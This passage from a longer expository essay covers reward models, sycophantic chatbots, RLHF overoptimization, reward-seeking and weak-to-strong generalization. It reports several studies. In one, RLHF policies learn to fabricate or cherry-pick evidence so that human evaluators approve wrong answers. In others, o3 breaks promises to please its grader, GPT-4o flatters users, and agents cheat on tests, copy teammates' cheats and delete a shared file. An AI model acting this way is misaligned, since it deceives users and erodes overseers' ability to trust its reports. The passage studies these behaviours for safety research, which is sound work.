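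Tyre had also raised the worry that "status" may just be a name for whatever people turned out to seek. If so, it was almost bound to survive cultural change. One critic had learned that being groomed is a sign of status in some primates, but felt no urge to be groomed more often. People pursue a specifically human kind of status, which human desires helped to define. Another critic pointed out that one can say a man is improving his standing among his friends if he goes out with them, or seeking a promotion if he stays at work. A defender replied that the idea still makes a prediction, because most things a person could do on a given evening would not raise their status.

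Byrnes doubts that people need a concept of status to seek it. Suppose Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a film star. He makes plans for both, but nothing in his mind has to connect them. His brainstem may mark each imagined future as desirable just because people in it like him. Tyre replies that people reach prestige from so many different starting points that a single learned concept seems more likely than many separate motives.

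The two views make different predictions when someone must choose between rank and affection. Suppose Bob can take a grander job among people whose opinion means nothing to him, or a humbler one among people he admires who would be pleased to have him. He should take the grander job if he pursues status as such, and the humbler one if he is driven by approval. Real people make both choices, which suggests more than one motive. Byrnes himself thinks there is a separate drive to be feared.

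Another suggestion was that the desire for status isn't inborn, and that anyone would learn to value status because it helps people get nearly everything else they want. Byrnes thinks people learn some of the desire this way, but that part of it is inborn and that this part is stronger in some people than in others.

Byrnes also explains why evolution could not have done the same for descendants. Predictors can respond to other people's feelings because those feelings share concepts with a person's own. But spreading one's genes triggers no inborn reaction, and the final count of descendants comes only after death, so a predictor would have nothing to learn from. If he is right, Tyre's example shows that a simple evaluator can reward some abstract things, but only those that already share concepts with feelings the evaluator can detect, which is much less encouraging for a developer who wants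 to choose the goal freely.

### Approval without anyone behind it

If the reward depends on believing that somebody who matters is pleased, it fails when that belief is false or when something else sets off the same predictors. Celebrities are an old example. A fan can put great effort into feeling close to Taylor Swift, who does not know the fan exists. Powerful people have a similar problem. They enjoy approval and can choose their company, so they tend to surround themselves with flatterers, and their subordinates want to please them anyway.

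Online approval is often shown as a number. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion sites. People tended to post again sooner when "likes" had been coming in faster, as a learner would if likes were a reward. According to *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* (2013), volunteers whose reward regions responded more to praise for themselves than to praise for others used social media more.

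Likes usually come from people, but a chatbot can express approval without anybody being pleased, and training on users' ratings tends to make it do so too readily. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In tests using forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

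Cheng's group then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These effects persisted when the researchers controlled for the style of the reply and for whether people thought a human had written it.

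That last result is hard to explain with a simple version of Approval Reward, under which a machine's praise should have little effect because nobody is feeling anything. People may respond to a chatbot as if it were a person even when they know it isn't, as they respond to photographs of smiles. Or the replies may have persuaded people by giving them reasons to think they were right.

A 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues partly separates these possibilities. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a flattering chatbot made political opinions more extreme and more certain, and made people rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. The chatbot's one-sided facts accounted for the more extreme opinions. Its validation accounted for how much people enjoyed talking to it, and may therefore be what brings users back.

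Chatbots may replace human company, but this is less certain. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and spent less time with other people, but participants chose how much to use it, so it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

People can discount approval when they have a reason to doubt it, as they did with polite smiles from someone they expected to reject them. Rathje's participants mostly had no such doubt, and rated the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the one that disagreed with them as biased. Warning people about flattery might not be enough. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that chose what to say in order to agree with the user. Even when the user knew the chatbot might be flattering and the chatbot told no lies, some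 conversations ended with the user confident of something false.

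## 2022 to 2026: policies that exploit their reward models

Chatbots flatter users partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the chatbot to score well with that model.

To build the evaluator, developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. After many thousands of these comparisons, they take a language model, alter it to produce a single number instead of text, and adjust it until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. This is the reward model. A common rule, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

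chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, 95%. When a person picks the lower-scoring answer, training moves the two scores closer together, and the more confident the prediction was, the more they move.

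In the next stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the chatbot (the policy) writes several responses to a prompt. The reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

Developers usually freeze the reward model during this stage, which makes it a fixed evaluator. It can evaluate far more than a taste bud can, because it is a language model with a good deal of knowledge, and they can retrain it at any time. Until they do, any error in its scores remains, and the policy has thousands of chances to come across it.

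### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for too long. Using people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

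They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

To compare runs, they needed a measure of how far each policy had moved from where it started. They used *KL divergence*, which takes the answers the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

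KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this number, the gold score under best-of-n sampling closely followed the curve

true reward = d(a − bd)

where *a* sets how fast the true reward climbs at first and *b* how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The curve peaks at a/2b and is back at zero at a/b. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.25, it runs as follows.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
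|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

On these numbers, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 gives no better result than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives no better result than taking an answer at random. The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

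Gao and colleagues had settled on this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve:

true reward = d(a − b log d)

The true reward falls more gently here, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice. Reinforcement learning also covers much more distance for the same improvement, so values of *d* cannot be compared between the two methods.

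Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons were harder to exploit, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered much less. When policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical.

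The larger policy, 500 times the size of its evaluator, did not seem to find more of the evaluator's errors than the smaller one did. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could.

### Lucky answers and giant eggs

Part of the trouble is luck. Suppose a proxy's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, and the other 2 points are error. Picking the highest scorers therefore favors answers that the proxy happened to overrate. But an answer that scores 6 points above average is still 3 points better on average, so errors like these shrink the gains from more selection without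 turning them into losses.

Gao and colleagues think the losses come mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the proxy may come to score length itself. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length adds anything. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

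This is very close to the case of the bird whose detector scored eggs by their length, since nothing in the detector's past had penalised going too far either. The comparison with superstimuli therefore holds for the falling part of the curve, but not for the lucky answers, which make the policy somewhat worse even among ordinary replies.

The gull chick and the policy differ more in how they come across the error. The chick pecks at a red rod because a biologist made one, while a policy produces its own answers, thousands at a time, and keeps whichever score best. Best-of-n sampling can find only answers that the starting policy would occasionally have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so after enough steps the policy may write answers it would never have written at the start.

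Reward models also lack habituation, which helps protect animals from artificial stimuli. Chicks lose interest in a dummy they see too often, but a frozen reward model gives a repeated answer the same score every time.

The closest thing to a remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *b* × *d* × log *k* to the true reward. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They assumed, but did not test, that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round. Retraining would also not stop answers from scoring too high by chance, because every new reward model has random errors of its own.

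### Keeping the policy close to home

If a reward model is reliable only near its training data, a developer can try to keep the policy there. The usual method subtracts a *KL penalty* from the reward:

reward = score − β × KL

With β at 0.1, a change that raises the score by 1 pays off only if it costs less than 10 units of KL.

In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had little more effect than stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, it raised the proxy's score but not the true reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their settings.

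KL is also a crude measure of how much a policy has changed. Rewording every answer raises it a lot without making the answers better or worse, while a drastic change on a few prompts barely raises the average. If a policy changed by a KL of 5 on one prompt in a thousand, its average KL would rise by only 0.005. A policy could therefore learn to bluff on the few questions that nobody can check with almost no effect on its average KL.

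Developers also can't predict how far a policy will go from the size of the penalty. In an experiment described in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), researchers increased the reward for certain kinds of formatting and trained policies under three penalties. In theory, a policy that trains for long enough should respond in inverse proportion to the penalty, so cutting the penalty to a quarter should quadruple the response. Instead, the response levelled off at slightly less than double.

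The paper conjectures that the training method itself restrains the policy, in addition to the penalty. Gao and colleagues had similarly noticed that their algorithm, which limited how fast the policy could change from one step to the next, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why. In the 2026 experiments, the restraint appeared when the reward for a behaviour went up but not when it went down, so developers cannot account for it simply by adding a constant to β.

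How far a policy can safely move depends on how much its reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out a limit on the true reward that a policy can gain from M comparisons with a KL allowance of K. Leaving out constants, it is

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The allowance should therefore be about log M. A smaller allowance makes the policy miss improvements, and a larger one risks letting it exploit the reward model's errors. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

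They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The best true reward grew with the square root of log M, much as predicted, and the pattern held when they deliberately made about a third of the labels wrong to imitate human inconsistency. They reweighted samples from the starting policy to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning, rather than training a policy that way.

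Some developers train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The comparisons are then the fixed signal, and a policy can exploit the gaps in them just as it exploits a reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), these policies overoptimize too, and the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning describes them well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

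### When people are the evaluator

A gold model is always right by definition, while people sometimes make mistakes. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their set-up therefore could not capture the difference between what people choose and what they want.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that difference on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies, and the other from judgements of the kind of argument this task required. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for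 each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people then judged the answers and ten computing students judged the programs, with time limits of three and ten minutes respectively and extra pay for correct judgements. The judges approved the outputs of all three policies more often after training, but the outputs were correct hardly any more often.

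| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the middle row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The policy had learned to make up or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

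None of these policies had trained on the evaluators' judgements. They had learned to exploit an automatic reward, and the same tricks worked on people, presumably because the reward had inherited people's weaknesses. This is more worrying than an overlong summary, which anyone can see is bad and reject, because these evaluators confidently approved wrong answers. However, the policies were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators would have caught more errors if their time had not been limited.

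OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

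A new signal doesn't need much weight to do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer's lead is

0.1(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.1 − 0.5w

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the ratings make up more than a fifth of it. In the mouse, a second evaluator in the gut corrected the tongue's mistake about sweetener. Here, adding a second evaluator made the combined reward worse, because the second had a weakness that the first lacked.

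OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users first, who liked it. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal their flaws. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the metrics were good.

### Exploiting a score and seeking it

The evidence can be explained without assuming that GPT-4o wanted approval. A flattering chatbot may have learned a habit of agreeing without any notion that it was being scored. Best-of-n sampling produces the same overoptimization curve without changing the policy, because it only picks the highest-scoring of the answers the policy already writes. Since a policy can exploit a reward model without having learned anything, exploitation alone is weak evidence of what a policy is trying to achieve.

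Højmark and colleagues reserve the term *reward-seeking* for a policy that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too. In their experiment on broken promises, the late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, which was close to its rate when its beliefs were left unchanged. It became honest once it believed that honesty would score well.

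This design replaced a simpler one that failed. In the earlier version, models trained on documents about a single authority, such as the grader, and its taste in programming style. The models tended to assume that everyone else shared that taste, so a model that switched styles might have been trying to please the user rather than the grader. The final version always describes two authorities with opposite tastes, such as the grader and users. The other authorities are OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The documents never show an AI system obeying the grader, because a model might simply imitate that system.

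To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They then applied it to o3, using harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones did. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, o3's choices changed little during training, so it had not just become more responsive to instructions in general.

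Learning to exploit a score can also lead a model to seek it. The researchers tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a test of the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The test found no increase in reward-seeking. This was one programmer's course project, and Olmo may have had much less of this training than o3, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

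### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how selection changes a population. Leaving aside effects such as mutation, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that merely tended to accompany good actions still spread, as the equation predicted, and a trait that accompanied bad ones declined.

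*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers predicted whether a particular misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They used two measurements, how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much better it scored than the alternatives, along with one constant fitted on a single run.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a general framework for these selection pressures. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

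Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer divides 40 training updates equally among the environments, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that scored well by 1.2. Each environment has a local trick that works only there, such as returning the exact value that one test looks for. Another strategy, figuring out what the grader checks and supplying it, works in every environment but starts with one-fiftieth of the weight of any local trick.

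| Environments | Updates that favour each local trick | Reward-seeking compared with a local trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 to 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 to 1 |

With one environment, both strategies grow at the same rate, so the trick keeps its lead. With ten environments, each trick grows during only four updates, while reward-seeking grows during all 40. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in a more careful toy model, where reward-seeking becomes dominant if there is enough variety, even if it starts out very rare.

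This reverses a lesson from CoinRun, where moving the coin around in a few levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Variety helped there because running to the right sometimes earned nothing. No training environment can make reward-seeking go unrewarded in the same way, since a policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well in every environment.

But sincerely trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, so variety in training should favour it too, wherever the grader rewards it. Variety puts narrow tricks at a disadvantage, but which general strategy training favours most probably depends on which is more common at the start and how often the grader is wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several related motives that training could favour about equally, and that some training techniques can make training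 favour good motives nearly as much.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) contains further figures.

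| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, so a more capable learner does not inevitably exploit its evaluator more. How developers train a model seems to matter a great deal. However, the figures include behavior other than fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is cheating by Gray Swan's definition, but it may reflect carelessness more than pursuit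 of a higher score.

A low rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have no inclination to cheat or it may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason. They picked the example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

Other tests produce much higher rates. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published results from its tests of hacking skills, counting any action outside the rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models broke the rules and that, when asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The institute's automated monitor misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

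Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

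Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. A pure reward-seeker would have little reason to copy an approach labeled as a failure. Agents apparently also imitate whatever they see their teammates do, and a better grader would not stop them. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

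## 2023 to 2026: strong models that learn more than their weak supervisors know

A strong learner can exploit its evaluator's mistakes, as a cheating agent does, but it can also ignore many of them and end up more accurate than the labels it trained on. OpenAI researchers named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. They had no such system to test, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the system.

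1. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels alone. The student had already gone through *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.
3. They trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

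The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half, of the gap. If the student were also right only 60% of the time, it would have recovered none of the gap.

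The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20% with the weakest supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
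| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | a chain of models, each labelling for a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training the student to predict the text of the replies |

The confidence reward had the largest effect, raising typical recovery on language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped much less when the two models were similar in size. No remedy worked on every task.

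The third task, reward modelling, which produces the evaluators in RLHF, had the worst results. Extra training on the replies raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30 to 40% only if the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking against correct labels. Burns and colleagues left open why this task was so much harder.

### Sarcastic reviews

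A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would copy every mistake. Whether it does depends largely on what the mistakes have in common.

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 300 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, the concept "the reviewer liked the film" fits 700 labels, and nothing else the student has learned is likely to fit more. The student would have to memorise the other 300 one by one to reproduce them. But if all 300 mistakes are sarcastic reviews that the supervisor took literally, the concept "the review uses kind words" fits all 1,000 labels, so the student is likely to learn that instead, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

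The 2023 students did some of each. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, as if it had learned the right concept first and the supervisor's errors later. Larger students still copied errors less than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

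Burns and colleagues warned that this last result may be too encouraging. Their students had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes, but a future model that has read a large share of what people have written may be very good at predicting human ones. Such a model might have the concept "what a person would say" readily available, and that concept fits every human label, right or wrong.

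### A point above the floor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that ties the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. They measure error as an average squared difference, and call the difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels the *misfit*:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

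So if the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1. If the student reproduces the supervisor's labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Everything the student could learn can be pictured as a flat floor, with the true answer as a point on the floor and the supervisor's labels as a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the floor closest to the labels, which is directly below them. The labels, the student and the truth then form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at the student. The squared distance from the labels to the truth (the supervisor's error) therefore equals the squared distance from the labels to the student (the misfit) plus the squared distance from the student to the truth (the student's error).

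The full theorem also applies when the set of functions the student could learn has boundaries, as long as any mixture of two functions in the set is also in the set. This condition holds when developers adjust only a network's last layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with KL divergence as the measure of misfit.

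Disagreement alone doesn't make a student better. A badly trained student may disagree with its supervisor a great deal, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not at the closest spot on the floor. The theorem also requires the truth to lie on or near the floor.

### Equal supervisors, unequal students

If the student cannot represent the truth exactly, it can do worse than its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two imaginary worlds. In both, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, the sum of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. Even perfect labels would leave the student with an error of 2.

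| | Error the student can represent | Error it filters out | Error with perfect labels | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second world | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The student learns whatever part of its supervisors' error it can represent, so it does better than they do in the first world and worse in the second. The supervisors' accuracy is the same in both worlds, so a developer cannot use it to determine which one applies.

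Examining the labels and the student more closely may not help either. Li and Cai construct another pair of worlds in which the supervisor gives the same labels and the student learns the same answers, but the correct answers differ. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. A developer needs some correct labels to tell these worlds apart. The number needed depends on how much the supervisors' labels leave undecided, and it can be small.

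Their mathematics assumes squared error and a student that learns linearly, and all their experiments use artificial data. They leave open how often real supervisors mislead developers like this.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% accurate teacher and reach 75%, and attributes the gain to differences in what the two models know. A student that is right about many of the examples the teacher gets wrong can combine its own knowledge with the teacher's. The researchers tested this on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite the results as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

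### Picking out a feature

Training also changes the student's concepts, which mostly stay fixed in these theories. Burns and colleagues tested this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Averaged over several language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% on a student first trained on weak labels. Training on weak labels, despite their errors, had thus made the correct answer easier to find inside the model. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

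Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how a strong model could learn more than its weak supervisor knows, using a small network that learns a reward. The reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed down where each direction lies for the strong model, but hasn't identified it exactly. The weak model has learned a single task and scores examples that the strong model generates.

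In the simulation, the inputs had 1,024 dimensions, and pretraining had narrowed the search for the right direction to 128 dimensions. Within 10,000 steps, many of the strong model's units for that task lined up almost perfectly with that direction. Its units for a second task kept the direction they had already learned.

For comparison, they trained the same network on accurate labels with inputs drawn from all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million steps it had not finished learning the first task, and it had overwritten much of what it had learned about the second. The two runs also used different inputs, so the weak labels can't take all the credit for the better result. The weakly supervised model had the advantage of being trained mostly on relevant examples.

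The theorem also guarantees only that the strong model's error will be about as low as the weak model's. It explains how a strong model can quickly learn what its supervisor knows without forgetting its other skills. It doesn't explain how the strong model becomes better than its supervisor at the supervisor's own task, but the misfit theory does.

Learned predictors play a similar role in Byrnes's theory of the brain, where the timing of a flinch picks out the concept "spider". In both cases, a crude signal can select a concept that the learner could not have learned from that signal alone.

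### Reward models on unfamiliar data

A concept that fits one set of labels may fit another badly. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this on predicting which of two answers people prefer, the task with the worst results in 2023. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters taught a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion taught a Qwen3 model with 8 billion.

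The experiments used six sets of preferences, three about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student trained on weak labels from one set and was then tested, without further training, on the other two sets on the same theme. Sets on the same theme still differ a good deal. For example, the preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful.

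Llama's results after training on HelpSteer3 show how much a change of data can lower accuracy (guessing would be right half the time).

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, simple training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model with correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

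The student with simple training did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Correct labels for its training data would have raised its accuracy only to 61%, while the same strong model reached 73% after training on correct labels from Anthropic Helpful itself. Most of the loss therefore came from training on different data and would have occurred even with perfect supervision.

The averages support the same conclusion. On unfamiliar datasets, students with simple training scored 6.4 points below strong models trained on correct labels for those datasets. About 5.2 points of the gap came from the change of data and 1.2 from the weak labels. Weak supervision still helped, since by the paper's figures these students beat their weak teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers, though sometimes by less than a point.

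*Anchoring* tries to preserve what the student learned in pretraining. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model, and penalise the student when its internal activity moves away from the copy's:

total loss = disagreement with the weak labels + λ × average squared change in internal activity

Here λ sets the penalty's strength. Unlike the KL penalty, this one acts on the representations behind a model's outputs. The weakest of the three penalties tested worked best, because the stronger ones stopped the student from learning the task.

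Anchoring cut the loss from weak labels on unfamiliar data from 1.2 points to 0.2, but it did not reduce the 5.2-point loss from the change of data. It also failed in some pairings. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

### A recovery of 1,537.5%

One Qwen student appeared to recover more than fifteen times the gap between its teacher and the ceiling. It had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the extra reward for confidence. The teacher was right 87.97% of the time, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%:

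(89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375, or 1,537.5%

The test set contained 1,222 comparisons, so the gap of 0.08 points amounted to about one comparison. Each model's accuracy varied by roughly half a point or more between training runs, several times the size of the gap. If the ceiling model had got one more comparison right, the student's recovery would have fallen by about half, even though the student's accuracy would have stayed the same.

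On Anthropic Harmless, the same student did 0.39 points worse than its teacher. A large recovery therefore does not necessarily mean a large improvement, or one that carries over to other data. The measure works well for the example with 60%, 70% and 80%, where the gap is far larger than chance variation. When the gap is small, the plain difference in accuracy is more informative.
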